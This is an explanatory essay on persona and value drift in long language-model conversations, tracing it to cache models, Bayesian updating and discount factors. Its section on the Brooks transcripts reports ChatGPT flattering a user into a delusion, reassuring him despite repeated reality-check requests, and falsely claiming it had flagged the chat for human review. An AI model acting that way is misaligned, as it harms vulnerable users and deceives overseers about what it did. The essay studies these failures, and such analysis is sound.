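# Persona and value drift in long conversations as a mix of context and prior

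## What drift means in a conversation with a language model

Persona drift is an unrequested change in the character a language model presents over a conversation. Value drift is a similar change in what the model treats as important, such as honesty or a user's welfare. A chatbot may start as a careful assistant and, two hundred messages later, write like a devoted follower. It may also start as the gruff pirate a games company specified and end up as an ordinary polite assistant. One explanation for both is that the model's behavior depends on both the text in front of it and defaults set by training, and a long conversation shifts the balance between them.

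### How a model produces a reply

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write a reply, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training has two main stages. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts books, code and forum threads well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that this requires the network to model the people who appear in such text, since how a thread continues depends on who is writing. In post-training, developers take dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the parameters so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and less harmful. The result is the default persona, the assistant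 character that appears when no one has asked for another role.

The context is all the text the model takes as input when it produces its next token, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. In a chat product, the context usually begins with a system prompt, which holds instructions from the developer or operator, followed by the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. The model's parameters don't change during the conversation. So if a model answers the same question differently at message 5 and at message 500, the cause is the change in context or random sampling, unless the company swapped the model between the two messages.

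Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, read earlier text through attention. At each token, the network scores the earlier tokens for relevance, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the information at those tokens. It repeats this many times with different scores. Because the weights sum to one, the weight given to each new message leaves less for the rest of the text, including the system prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a hypothesis along these lines, in which a growing conversation gradually outweighs the original instruction. This does not have to happen, since a network can learn to score a distant instruction very highly.

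### Persona and values

A persona is the character a model presents through its manner, its account of itself, its boundaries and its typical choices. Values are the parts of that character that lead the model to prefer some outcomes to others. A model states its values when it tells a researcher whether it would ever flatter a user, and shows them when a user asks its opinion of a worthless proof. Stated values can differ from the values a model shows, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

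A model's manner can also change while its choices stay the same. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark that compared 23 models in long programming sessions, found drift concentrated in behaviour that depends on identity and register. That finding alone does not show whether the models' choices on weightier matters changed.

### Three reference points

Researchers have measured drift against different baselines. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* defines it as progressive divergence from the role described in the system prompt. Lu and colleagues, in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), measured drift from the model's default persona. They gave the model no system prompt, had a second model play the user, and tracked how far the first model's internal activity moved away from its usual assistant pattern.

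The remaining option is the same model's answer to the same question with no conversation behind it. *SPASM* (2026), a system that generates dialogues between simulated people, puts fixed questions, or probes, to each persona before a dialogue starts and again as it proceeds. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning, and computes

$$\operatorname{Drift}_t = d_{\cos}(\operatorname{emb}(r_t), \operatorname{emb}(r_0)),$$

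where r₀ is the answer before the dialogue, r_t is the answer at turn t, and d_cos is the cosine distance, which is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. The number shows how far an answer has moved and gives no hint whether the move was for the better. *SPASM* keeps the persona in place for the baseline. An experimenter who removes the persona's instructions as well gets the default persona's answer to that question, which is a different baseline.

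An invented example shows how the three measurements can differ. A garden shop writes a system prompt for "Marlow", a blunt old gardener who speaks in short sentences and never praises a customer. A tester opens by asking Marlow whether to plant a lemon tree outdoors in Aberdeen. Marlow says no, frost will kill it, lovely idea though, which already includes a little praise. The tester chats amiably for thirty messages and asks again. Marlow now calls it a wonderful thought, regrets that a lemon tree is unlikely to survive a Scottish winter, and suggests a pot by a sunny window. This reply is a large departure from the system prompt. It is no departure from the default persona, because the model would write much the same with no system prompt. It is a moderate departure from the opening answer, because the tone has changed but the gardening advice is the same.

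The tester then spends a hundred messages telling the model how unusually warm her garden is and asks a third time. The model replies, "Plant it. Frost won't touch it." A grader who checks style against the system prompt will conclude that the Marlow persona has returned. The other two comparisons give their worst result so far, because the advice is now wrong.

### Two directions

Marlow is an instructed persona, a role set by text at the start of the conversation. When Marlow turns into a polite assistant, the instructed persona has weakened and the default persona has grown stronger. When Marlow, or a model with no assigned role, begins to endorse the user's theory about her garden, the conversation has weakened the default persona. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites research on both kinds of change under one definition, a gradual move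 away from the personality the provider specified.

Any explanation of drift as a mix of context and prior has to account for two opposite outcomes. In the fading case, the defaults from training override part of the context, while in the other case the context overrides the defaults. A rule that gives recent text more influence predicts the second outcome directly. It predicts the first only if we also assume, plausibly, that the system prompt is old text by then and that a run of ordinary questions resembles the dialogues on which developers trained the assistant.

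### What does not count as drift

A model that plays a villain at the user's request is following instructions. Role-play becomes drift only if the villain's views carry over into answers outside the game. A justified change of position is not drift either, because the model ought to answer differently when a user presents a good argument or a new measurement. One rough test is to put the argument by itself into a new conversation. If the model's answer shifts just as much there, the argument caused the change rather than the long conversation.

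*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes intent drift, a failure in which a user revises or withdraws part of a task but the old version still influences the final answer. This is nearly the reverse of a fading persona, because the old text keeps too much influence. A control experiment in the paper is still useful for research on personas. The researchers stated the final task in the first message, then added neutral confirmations until the dialogue had as many turns as the dialogues with revisions. The mean score was 0.734, compared with 0.778 when the task came in a single message and 0.469 when the user kept revising it. On these tasks, the extra turns alone did little harm. A persona might be more fragile than a task specification, but the result is a reason not to treat the number of turns as a cause in itself.

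Other changes start outside the conversation. A company may replace the model during a chat that runs for weeks. Software may also lose the system prompt. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) cites reports of this happening in several agent programs when a session resumed. If the persona then disappears, the cause is the missing instruction rather than the influence of later text.

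### The Brooks transcripts and OpenAI's response

Drift drew wide public attention through cases of users who came to harm in long conversations. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported one of them for the *New York Times*, in an article that DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi in simple terms. Over the next 21 days he spent about 300 hours in the conversation, writing 90,000 words while ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He came to believe that he had found a new mathematics that could take down the internet. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

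Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, saw the tone change from straightforward to flattering early on, apparently within the first eight hours. In a small test, Hill and Freedman gave two other models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, excerpts of fewer than 20 messages and asked for the next reply. Both models replied much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation the excerpt came from. But when Brooks described his discoveries to Gemini in a separate chat, it estimated the chance that they were real at close to zero.

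This comparison is informal. The separate chat contained a summary instead of a transcript, and Brooks may have used a different version of Gemini. Still, the comparison suggests that the text in the context was a cause, and that a fairly small amount of the right text was enough.

For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the million words of transcripts with automatic classifiers that OpenAI had developed in research with MIT. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness, according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Shares that high do not show a trend, and they fit a model that leaned towards agreement from the beginning almost as well as one that shifted in the first hours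 and stayed there. OpenAI had withdrawn an excessively flattering update the month before, as Hill and Freedman note.

Adler's analysis also includes a case in which ChatGPT's words did not match its actions. When Brooks finally demanded that it report its own behaviour to OpenAI, ChatGPT assured him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it had no means of doing.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as an exchange grows. Its example was a model that correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that violates the safeguards. The model's parameters do not change during a chat, so "degrade" must mean that their influence on the reply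 weakens.

A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would route conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem at more length before answering. In October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it tested its latest models on long conversations selected as likely to cause failures, and estimated that the models stayed over 95% reliable. In May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short notes that carry signs of danger from one conversation to another, and training to notice such signs as they build up. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

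The May update works by giving some of the context more influence. An earlier message about despair should change how a model interprets a later request that seems innocent. A model that ignored the conversation would not drift, but it would miss the warning in the earlier message.

### The mixing explanation

The explanation in terms of context and prior rests on four premises.

1. Training rewards the use of recent text. A name or a tone that has just appeared is likely to appear again, so a network that exploits this predicts better.
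2. Models weigh that text against a prior, meaning what they would predict or do before taking the current context into account.
3. Models infer personas in the same way. Earlier lines are evidence about what sort of character is speaking, and the next line follows from the inference.
4. Drift in real dialogue follows from the other three.

It is almost true by definition that context causes drift, because the model's parameters do not change during a conversation. The premises add a claim about how the model weighs context against its prior, and some are better supported than others. The first is hard to dispute. To support the third, Marks and colleagues cite a technique from before post-training became standard, in which developers could get a rudimentary assistant from a purely pretrained model by placing fourteen sample conversations in its context. However, they are unsure how much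 of an assistant's behaviour such inference explains. *The persona selection model*, a shorter companion piece from Anthropic, also raises the concern that longer and more intensive post-training could make models less persona-like.

The fourth premise is the least certain. A model could infer personas from context as described and still drift for another reason, such as a trained habit of agreeing with users. The Brooks transcripts are compatible with either explanation, or with both.

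The balance between context and prior is often written as a mixing weight, λ, where recent text contributes the share λ of a prediction and the fixed model contributes 1 − λ. Suppose a model warns against the lemon tree 95% of the time with an empty context, and the recent conversation taken alone would favour a warning 15% of the time. If the model in fact warns 55% of the time, a λ of 0.5 describes its behaviour. In the cache models of earlier decades, λ was an actual number in the program. A transformer contains no such number, and its trained parameters and context interact at every step. Even the 15% is hypothetical, because nobody can run the model without its training.

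## Adaptive language models that mix recent text with a fixed model

From the late 1980s, speech recognition engineers built adaptive language models, which combine a fixed model, trained once on a large body of text, with a record of recent words. These models are far cruder than a chatbot, but they mix the two with an explicit weight, λ, so one can calculate exactly how much the recent text contributed to a prediction. Their results show when the recent text helps and what happens when it contains mistakes.

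### The cache model

A speech recogniser chooses between words that sound alike by combining an acoustic score with a language model's estimate of how likely each word is. In the 1980s the language model was usually a trigram model, which estimates a word's probability from how often it followed the two preceding words in a training text. These frequencies do not change while somebody dictates. Kuhn (1988), in *A Cache-Based Natural Language Model for Speech Recognition*, illustrated the problem with an example. Suppose that in the training text "man" followed "the old" 10% of the time and "band" followed it 1% of the time. A speaker who has mentioned a band in several recent sentences, and no man, now says "the old" and then a word that could be either. A human listener would expect "band", but the trigram model still gives "man" ten times the probability of "band".

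Kuhn's remedy was a cache of recent words, with a name borrowed from the small, fast memory in which a computer keeps data it has just used. Kuhn and de Mori (1990), in *A cache-based natural language model for speech recognition*, brought the idea to a journal audience. In its simplest form, the model is

$$P(w) = \lambda\,P_{\text{cache}}(w) + (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{fixed}}(w).$$

Here P_cache(w) is the fraction of words in the cache that are w. If the cache holds the last 500 words and three of them are "band", then P_cache("band") is 3/500, or 0.006. Kuhn's own version first predicted the next word's part of speech, and it kept a separate cache of up to 200 words for each of the most common parts of speech.

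Kuhn tried three values of λ in an early test of this design, *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words*, also from 1988. For singular nouns, a λ of 0.2 multiplied the average probability of the correct word by 2.3, and a λ of 0.5 multiplied it by 2.0. A λ of 0.9 made the predictions worse than having no cache, by a factor of 1.5. For prepositions, a small set of words that recur constantly, 0.5 was the best of the three values, and even 0.9 helped a great deal. The best weight therefore depended on the kind of word being predicted, and for nouns it was easy to give recent text too much weight.

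### Perplexity and decay

The standard score for a language model is perplexity. A model that gives equal probability to 100 words has a perplexity of 100, so the number is roughly how many equally likely words the model is choosing between. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, defines it as the geometric average of the inverse probabilities that the model gave to the words of a test text:

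$$\text{PP} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/N}.$$

Lower is better. A model that halves its perplexity has doubled the typical probability it gives to the word that actually comes next.

Kuhn's thesis reported that adding the cache cut perplexity from 332 to 107. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because he kept samples of the same kind of text next to each other in the test, which favors a cache. He and De Mori also later published corrections to their journal article, and other researchers have found smaller gains.

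In 1997, Clarkson and Robinson, in *Language Model Adaptation Using Mixtures and an Exponentially Decaying Cache*, questioned another feature of the design. An ordinary cache of 500 words gives the same weight to the last word and to the word 500 places back, and gives no weight to the word before that. They replaced this sudden cut-off with exponential decay:

$$P_{\text{cache}}(w_i) = \beta \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} I(w_i = w_j)\, e^{-\alpha (i-j)}.$$

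The indicator I equals 1 when the earlier word matches and 0 otherwise. The decay rate α sets how fast old words lose influence, and β scales the results so that they sum to one. The best rate was 0.005 per word. At that rate, each further word multiplies an old word's weight by e^(−0.005), a discount factor ρ of about 0.995. The weight halves after ln 2 / 0.005, or about 139, words.

Take a word with a fixed probability of 0.0001 that has already occurred 20, 50 and 200 words back in a long text. Its three occurrences have weights of 0.905, 0.779 and 0.368, which add up to 2.05. In a long text β is about 0.005, so P_cache is about 0.0103. With a λ of 0.1, the mixed probability is

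$$0.1 \times 0.0103 + 0.9 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0011,$$

which is eleven times the fixed value. Had the same three occurrences been 400, 450 and 490 words back, the result would have been about 0.00025, or two and a half times the fixed value. An ordinary cache of 500 words would give 0.0007 in both cases.

Clarkson and Robinson tested their models on the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words from more than 4,000 sources. They used 90% of it for training and held back the rest.

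| Model | Perplexity | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed trigram model | 165.5 | |
| With ordinary cache, best size (500 words) | 144.7 | 13% |
| With decaying cache, rate 0.005 | 141.8 | 14% |
| With 30 topic models | 126.8 | 23% |
| With 30 topic models and decaying cache | 115.9 | 30% |

Most of the decaying cache's benefit came from having a cache at all. Decay took off only another three points, so these figures are weak evidence for any particular forgetting curve.

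The topic models in the table adapt to recent text differently from a cache. Clarkson and Robinson automatically sorted the training texts into clusters, trained a trigram model on each cluster, and predicted the next word with a weighted sum of these models and one trained on all the texts. As a text went on, the weights shifted towards the clusters whose models had predicted it well so far. Unlike a cache, which can only raise the probability of words that have already occurred, a topic mixture can raise the probability of "goalkeeper" after a few sentences about football that don't mention one. This makes it a closer analogue of a change in persona, which also affects words that have not yet appeared in the conversation.

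### Learning the mixing weight

Clarkson and Robinson did not choose λ by hand. After every tenth of a test text, they recalculated the value that would have best predicted the text so far and used it for the next tenth. The method, expectation-maximisation, alternates between two steps. With a provisional λ, it calculates for each past word the share of its probability that came from the cache:

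$$r_i = \frac{\lambda P_{\text{cache}}(w_i)}{\lambda P_{\text{cache}}(w_i) + (1-\lambda) P_{\text{fixed}}(w_i)}.$$

The new λ is the average of these shares. Repeating the two steps never makes the past text less probable, and λ settles at a stable value.

The best λ usually lies between 0 and 1. Suppose three words in ten are in the cache, which gives each of them ten times the probability that the fixed model does. The other seven are new, so the cache gives them zero probability. The best λ is then 0.22. Setting λ to 1 would make every new word impossible, while setting it to 0 would ignore the cache's information about the words that recur. The best λ stays at 0.22 however long the text becomes, provided the proportions stay the same.

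In *A Dynamic Language Model for Speech Recognition* (1991), Jelinek, Merialdo and colleagues added a cache to IBM's dictation system and gave the cache a fitted weight between 0.07 and 0.28, depending on its size and on the fixed model. They also tried letting the weight depend on the current word, with about 50 separate settings, but found no improvement on new text.

A new document is a problem because the cache is nearly empty. Kuhn considered letting the cache's weight rise as it filled, but settled for ignoring each cache until it held five words. Goodman let the weights grow linearly with the number of words so far in the document, up to a maximum word count. But when his program fitted this function to data, it nearly always set the maximum near one million words, the highest value he allowed. It also made the slope so slight that the growth was "essentially ignored", and an article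 of a few hundred words would hardly have changed the weights.

The influence of context can grow even when λ stays fixed. Jelinek and colleagues held λ at 0.2 while five speakers dictated 14 documents. Compared with the fixed model, the cache reduced recognition errors by 6% in the first 100 words and by 24% between words 500 and 800. The test was small, about 5,000 words in all, but it makes sense that the benefit grew, because a fuller cache contains more of the words that are about to recur. So if a chatbot's behaviour moves further from its defaults late in a conversation, the reason may be that the context contains more text favouring the same behaviour, rather than that the model has begun to weigh context more heavily.

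### Two kinds of mixing

A cache model applies its weights anew at each word, as if either component could have produced it. Another approach is to assume that a single source produced the whole text and try to infer which one. Both methods predict the next word with a weighted average, but their weights behave very differently as the text grows.

Goodman's sentence mixture models apply the single-source assumption to one sentence at a time. In business news, for example, reports on the financial markets are full of numbers and company names, while general news stories are not. Goodman gave each sentence type j a starting probability σ_j, and calculated the probability of a sentence as

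$$P(w_1 \ldots w_N) = \sum_j \sigma_j \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(w_i \mid w_{i-2}, w_{i-1}, s_j).$$

The product is inside the sum, so one type has to account for every word of the sentence, whereas a cache model sums over its components separately at each word. Goodman starts again from the same σ_j at every new sentence, so evidence does not build up across a document.

Without that restart, the evidence accumulates. Suppose that either source A or source B wrote the whole text, and that π_n is the probability of A after n words. By Bayes' rule, each new word multiplies the odds of A by the ratio of the probabilities that the two sources give it. If each source draws its words independently, taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

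$$\log\frac{\pi_n}{1-\pi_n} = \log\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P_A(w_i)}{P_B(w_i)}.$$

The left-hand side is the log odds of A. If A really did write the text, a word w occurs with probability P_A(w), so the average contribution of a word is

$$D(A\,\|\,B) = \sum_w P_A(w)\log\frac{P_A(w)}{P_B(w)}.$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of B from A. It is never negative, because −log x is at least 1 − x for any positive x. The sum is therefore at least the total of P_A(w) − P_B(w) over the words that A uses, which is zero or more. The divergence is zero only when the two sources are identical. After n words from A, the log odds have risen by about nD, and the probability of B has shrunk roughly in proportion to e^(−nD). If B wrote the text, the log odds fall at an average rate of D(B‖A), which usually differs from D.

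Suppose two letter-writers differ only in how often they use exclamation marks. Ann ends 60% of her sentences with one, and Ben ends 20% of his with one. When Ann is writing, each sentence adds on average 0.6 ln 3 + 0.4 ln 0.5, or about 0.38, to the log odds in her favour. A reader who began 99% sure that the writer was Ben would, on average, reach even odds after 12 sentences and be about 99% sure it was Ann after 24.

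Now suppose that Ann and Ben write the letter together and toss a coin to decide who writes each sentence. Word-by-word mixing, applied here to sentences, handles this well, and the learned weight settles near one half. Single-source inference cannot represent a letter with two writers. Its log odds change much more by chance than through any steady trend. After 400 sentences, a reader who uses it and started with even odds will usually be more than 99% sure that one of the two wrote the whole letter, and it is largely luck which one.

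The two kinds of mixing therefore lead to different patterns of drift. If a language model mixes context and prior word by word, it can settle at a stable compromise between them over a long conversation. If it infers a single character behind the whole conversation, its weight should move towards one extreme, and a small but consistent difference in the text should eventually outweigh a strong prior. This second prediction assumes that each piece of evidence counts fully. However, repeated phrases are not independent evidence, and a model that discounts older text, as large language models seem to do, would accumulate less evidence.

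### Neural caches and dynamic evaluation

By the 2010s, recurrent neural networks had replaced trigram models as the best fixed models. Such a network processes text one word at a time and summarises what it has processed in a list of numbers called a hidden state. Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, used these summaries to make the cache more selective. Their neural cache stores each past hidden state h_i together with the word that followed it, and looks for past states that resemble the current one, h_t:

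$$P_{\text{cache}}(w) \propto \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} I(w = x_{i+1})\,\exp(\theta\, h_t \cdot h_i).$$

Here x_{i+1} is the word stored with h_i, and the product h_t · h_i is large when the two situations are similar. The parameter θ controls how much the similarity matters. When θ is zero, all stored words count equally and the formula becomes Kuhn's ordinary cache. The rest of the method, including λ and the weighted average, is unchanged. An old word can now have more influence than a recent one if it followed a passage similar to the current one. A transformer's attention also weights earlier text by learned similarity, so this cache is closer to modern models than one that counts words by age.

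The cache improved the network's predictions without retraining. On Penn Treebank, a standard test made from *Wall Street Journal* articles, perplexity fell from 82.3 to 72.1. On WikiText-2, made from Wikipedia articles, it fell from 99.3 to 68.9 with a cache of 2,000 words.

A test on passages from novels showed the weakness of using a single λ. The LAMBADA task is to predict the last word of a passage, using passages chosen because people could predict that word only after reading the earlier sentences. In more than 83% of them, the word had already appeared, and the neural cache lowered perplexity from 4,088 to 138. In a control set of ordinary passages, where only 14% of the final words had appeared before, the cache raised perplexity from 94 to 129. Grave and his co-authors suggested recalculating λ from the current hidden state.

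Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, took a more drastic approach and changed the network itself as it processed the test text. The program predicts a short segment (five words in their word-level tests), measures its error, and adjusts the parameters a little so that the segment would have been more probable. In its basic form the update is

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla L(s_i) + \kappa\,(\theta_g - \theta_{i-1}),$$

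where θ now stands for the network's parameters, s_i is the latest segment, L is the prediction error and η is the size of the step. The last term pulls the parameters back towards their original trained values, θ_g. Each adjustment therefore loses a fraction κ of its effect at every later segment, so the method has its own discount factor of 1 − κ.

Dynamic evaluation reduced the perplexity of one of the strongest networks of the time from 57.7 to 51.1 on Penn Treebank and from 66.1 to 44.3 on WikiText-2. A neural cache on nearly the same network had reached 52.8 and 52.0, respectively. The gains from dynamic evaluation show how much useful information recent text still held for a network whose hidden state already summarized that text. Unlike that network, a chatbot keeps its parameters fixed.

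### Domain shift

Recent text should matter most when the fixed model fits badly. In the earlier example, three words in ten were in the cache, and the cache gave them ten times their fixed probability. The best λ was 0.22, which lowers perplexity by 14%. If the fixed model is much worse, so that the cache gives the same words 100 times their fixed probability, the best λ rises only to 0.29, because the cache still doesn't help predict the other seven words. But the reduction in perplexity grows to 54%. Recent text now supplies almost all of the probability assigned to the recurring words, so it can have a very large influence on particular words even when λ is modest.

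Ueberla (1997), in *Domain Adaptation with Clustered Language Models*, defines a domain as a set of documents that share some property, such as a topic or a style. Domain shift is the move from one such set to another. He trained a model on 35 million words of patents and used it to recognise speech from the *Wall Street Journal*, where it got nearly half the words wrong. He then adapted it with varying amounts of newspaper text. With 200 words, a model trained on the newspaper text alone had a perplexity of 6,130, while a model that combined them with the patents had 848. With 125,000 words, the combined model still had the lower perplexity, at 420 against 593, but both models got 33% of words wrong. The patents were a poor prior, but they helped a great deal when there was little newspaper text.

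The fullest comparison of small and large shifts comes from Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017), in *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*. Their cache keeps every hidden state and the word that came next, which can mean millions of entries, and at each step it retrieves the 1,024 or so that best match the current state. They trained a fixed network on two million words of news from 2007 and tested it on text from later years and other domains, comparing the unbounded cache with a local cache that held only recent words.

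| Test text | Fixed model | Local cache | Unbounded cache | Reduction with unbounded cache |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News, 2008 | 237.6 | 234.5 | 191.4 | 19% |
| News, 2011 | 268.8 | 265.2 | 214.3 | 20% |
| Political and economic commentary | 342.7 | 288.5 | 191.1 | 44% |
| Web pages | 689.3 | 593.4 | 383.4 | 44% |
| Wikipedia | 1,003.2 | 316.5 | 337.4 | 66% |
| Books | 687.1 | 240.3 | 237.2 | 65% |

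As expected, the reductions were smaller for later news (about a fifth) than for other domains (two fifths to two thirds). However, the sentences in the news and web collections were in random order, which left a local cache almost nothing to use. Its poor results on later news may therefore be due as much to the shuffling as to the small shift. Shuffling affects the unbounded cache less, and the reductions still differ between two shuffled collections, at 20% for news from 2011 and 44% for web pages.

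The other complication is that some of the unbounded cache's benefit came from having more data. Each test ran to ten million words, so by the end the cache held five times as much text as the network had trained on. Even on news from 2007, where there was no shift, the cache lowered perplexity by 25%.

In the earlier neural cache paper, Grave and colleagues added a cache to two versions of their network, one trained on 2 million words of Wikipedia and the other on 103 million. The cache lowered perplexity by 31% for the first and 16% for the second. Both were tested on the same text, so the smaller gain must come from the stronger prior.

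Krause and colleagues tested an extreme shift by giving Spanish speeches from the European Parliament to a network trained on English Wikipedia text that contained very little Spanish. The advantage of dynamic evaluation peaked after 2,000 to 3,000 characters on English text, but on Spanish it was much larger and still growing when the test ended at 10,000. They then had both versions continue the Spanish text they had just processed. The adapted network kept producing real and invented Spanish words, while the fixed network soon lapsed into English in the style of its training data.

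That lapse resembles the fading of an instructed persona. But the fixed network was small and could carry only a limited summary of the text in its hidden state, whereas a transformer can still attend to the original instruction. More generally, domain shift suggests that context should influence a chatbot more in conversations unlike anything in its post-training, and some topics do seem to produce more drift than others.

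### Errors in the cache

In the perplexity tests above, every word in the cache was correct, but a speech recogniser has to fill its cache with its own guesses. To see how much this matters, Clarkson and Robinson replaced some of the past words with random ones. The decaying cache beat the fixed model only when no more than about 30% of the words were wrong. Topic mixtures still helped with up to about 50% wrong, probably because a topic depends on many words, so a few wrong ones do little to obscure it.

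Random errors are a mild test of the cache because a word chosen at random from a vocabulary of 65,000 will hardly ever compete with the right word later on. A recogniser's own errors sound like what the speaker said, so they will compete again when the speaker repeats it. If the recogniser transcribes "band" as "man", the cache makes "man" more probable the next time the speaker says "band".

This feedback may help explain why, as Clarkson and Robinson (1998) observed in *The Applicability of Language Model Adaptation for the Broadcast News Task*, adaptive models had consistently lowered perplexity but had "seldom" brought a corresponding fall in recognition errors. Similarly, Goodman's best combination of techniques, which included caching, cut perplexity by 38% but word errors by only 8.9%. The 24% reduction in errors that Jelinek and colleagues found late in documents is an exception,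 but their cache held text with the recognition errors corrected. *Information-Weighted Neural Cache Language Models for ASR* (2018) is another exception, reporting significant reductions in word errors with a neural cache on *Wall Street Journal* speech.

### What carries over to a chatbot

Nobody corrects a chatbot's replies before later ones build on them, and there is no acoustic signal to check them against, as there is in speech recognition. Krause and colleagues noted that under dynamic evaluation, a network that adapts to text it is generating becomes more likely to repeat patterns in that text.

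With a decaying cache, this feedback slows a word's return to its fixed probability. Suppose that probability is p, and by chance the word currently has a larger share, c, of the cache. When the model writes its own text, the next word is this one with probability λc + (1 − λ)p, so each new word closes, on average, a fraction (1 − ρ)(1 − λ) of the gap between c and p. If a person were writing and used the word at its normal rate p, the fraction would be 1 − ρ. With a decay rate of 0.005, the gap halves in 139 words when a person writes, 154 words when the model writes with a λ of 0.1, and about 1,390 words with a λ of 0.9.

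Feedback therefore makes a chance deviation last longer, and much longer when λ is high. But on average the output always moves back towards the fixed model, so copying alone cannot explain why chatbots would drift consistently in one direction, such as towards flattery. In this model, a consistent direction has to come from text that someone else adds or from a fixed model that already leans that way.

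With single-source inference, self-generated text has a more lasting effect. A program that starts with a 90% weight on one character and 10% on another, then generates text on its own, settles on the first in about 90% of runs and the second in about 10%. The average weight across runs stays the same, but each run settles on one character. Identical chatbots given identical prompts could therefore end up behaving very differently just because their early replies were sampled randomly.

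Other features of these models do not apply to chatbots. Their designers fitted λ to improve text prediction, and a chatbot that echoes a deluded user does well by that standard. Post-training rewards other things, such as being helpful and declining dangerous requests, so there is no reason to expect a chatbot to have the λ that predicts text best. There is also no reason to expect the influence of earlier text to decay at Clarkson and Robinson's rate. At 0.005 per word, a system prompt would lose more than 99% of its weight within 1,000 words, and no chatbot could hold a role for more than a few exchanges.

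The largest difference between a cache model and a chatbot is that the cache records which words occurred but not what they meant. The garden shop's system prompt tells Marlow never to praise a customer. In a cache model, that instruction would make the word "praise" more likely in Marlow's replies. A chatbot can usually read the instruction as a prohibition, and however much weight it gives the system prompt, that weight applies to what the prompt implies about how Marlow should speak.

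## How large language models discount older evidence

A transformer has no built-in decay rate, so it takes experiments to find out whether older text counts for less. Nobody knows how much influence each sentence of ordinary prose should have, so several research groups have used coin flips and dice, where a formula gives the right answer.

### A Bayesian learner with a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over the possible values of θ and revises it after every flip. The usual choice is the Beta distribution,

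$$p(\theta) \propto \theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1},$$

because updating it takes nothing more than counting. The learner adds one to α for each head and one to β for each tail, and predicts heads on the next flip with probability α/(α + β). The starting values of α and β act like imaginary flips made before the real ones. If both are 1, every value of θ is equally likely at the start.

Call the starting count s = α + β and the starting estimate m = α/s. After n flips with k heads, the prediction is

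$$\frac{\alpha+k}{s+n} = \frac{n}{s+n}\cdot\frac{k}{n} + \frac{s}{s+n}\cdot m.$$

This is a weighted average of context and prior, as in a cache model, but here the weight on context, λ = n/(s + n), rises towards one as the number of flips n grows. With a starting count s of 10, the prior has half the weight after ten flips and one eleventh after a hundred.

The formula gives every flip the same weight, however long ago it happened, which is correct unless someone swapped the coin halfway through.

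### Statements and examples

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested openly available models of up to 12 billion parameters. They used 50 wordings of prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of continuing with "heads" and "tails". Every model started with a bias towards heads, and in some cases the bias was large.

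The researchers then stated a bias in the prompt, for example that the coin lands on heads 20% of the time. This had little effect on base models (those without post-training), which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Post-trained models matched the stated bias somewhat better, especially when it was 0% or 100%.

Example flips in the prompt changed the predictions more than the statement did. Three examples already improved the predictions considerably, but a hundred did not remove the error completely. Larger models were no better at using the examples, and in Pythia, a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest was if anything worse. The paper's experiments with dice gave similar results.

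A persona in a system prompt is a statement, while the model's earlier replies are examples. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that which of the two has more influence depends on how the model is asked. When Llama-3.1-8B continued a list of 64 coin flips, a rise of 10 percentage points in the list's share of heads raised its probability of heads by 7.4 points, while the same rise in a stated rate raised it by 0.1 points. When the model was asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, the list's effect was only 0.2 points and the stated rate's was 9.9. In two models of around 30 billion parameters, the answer to that question also followed the list.

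If personas work similarly, a small model could describe itself the way its system prompt does while behaving the way it did in its recent replies. Asking the model about its character would then not reveal the drift.

### Fitted discount factors

To see whether old flips lose influence, Gupta and colleagues generated sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads was 0.75 for the first 50 and 0.25 for the rest. They recorded each model's prediction after every flip. An ordinary Bayesian learner adapts slowly to such a switch because the first 50 flips keep their full weight. The models adapted faster. The researchers described this with a discount factor, written here as ρ, in the update rule

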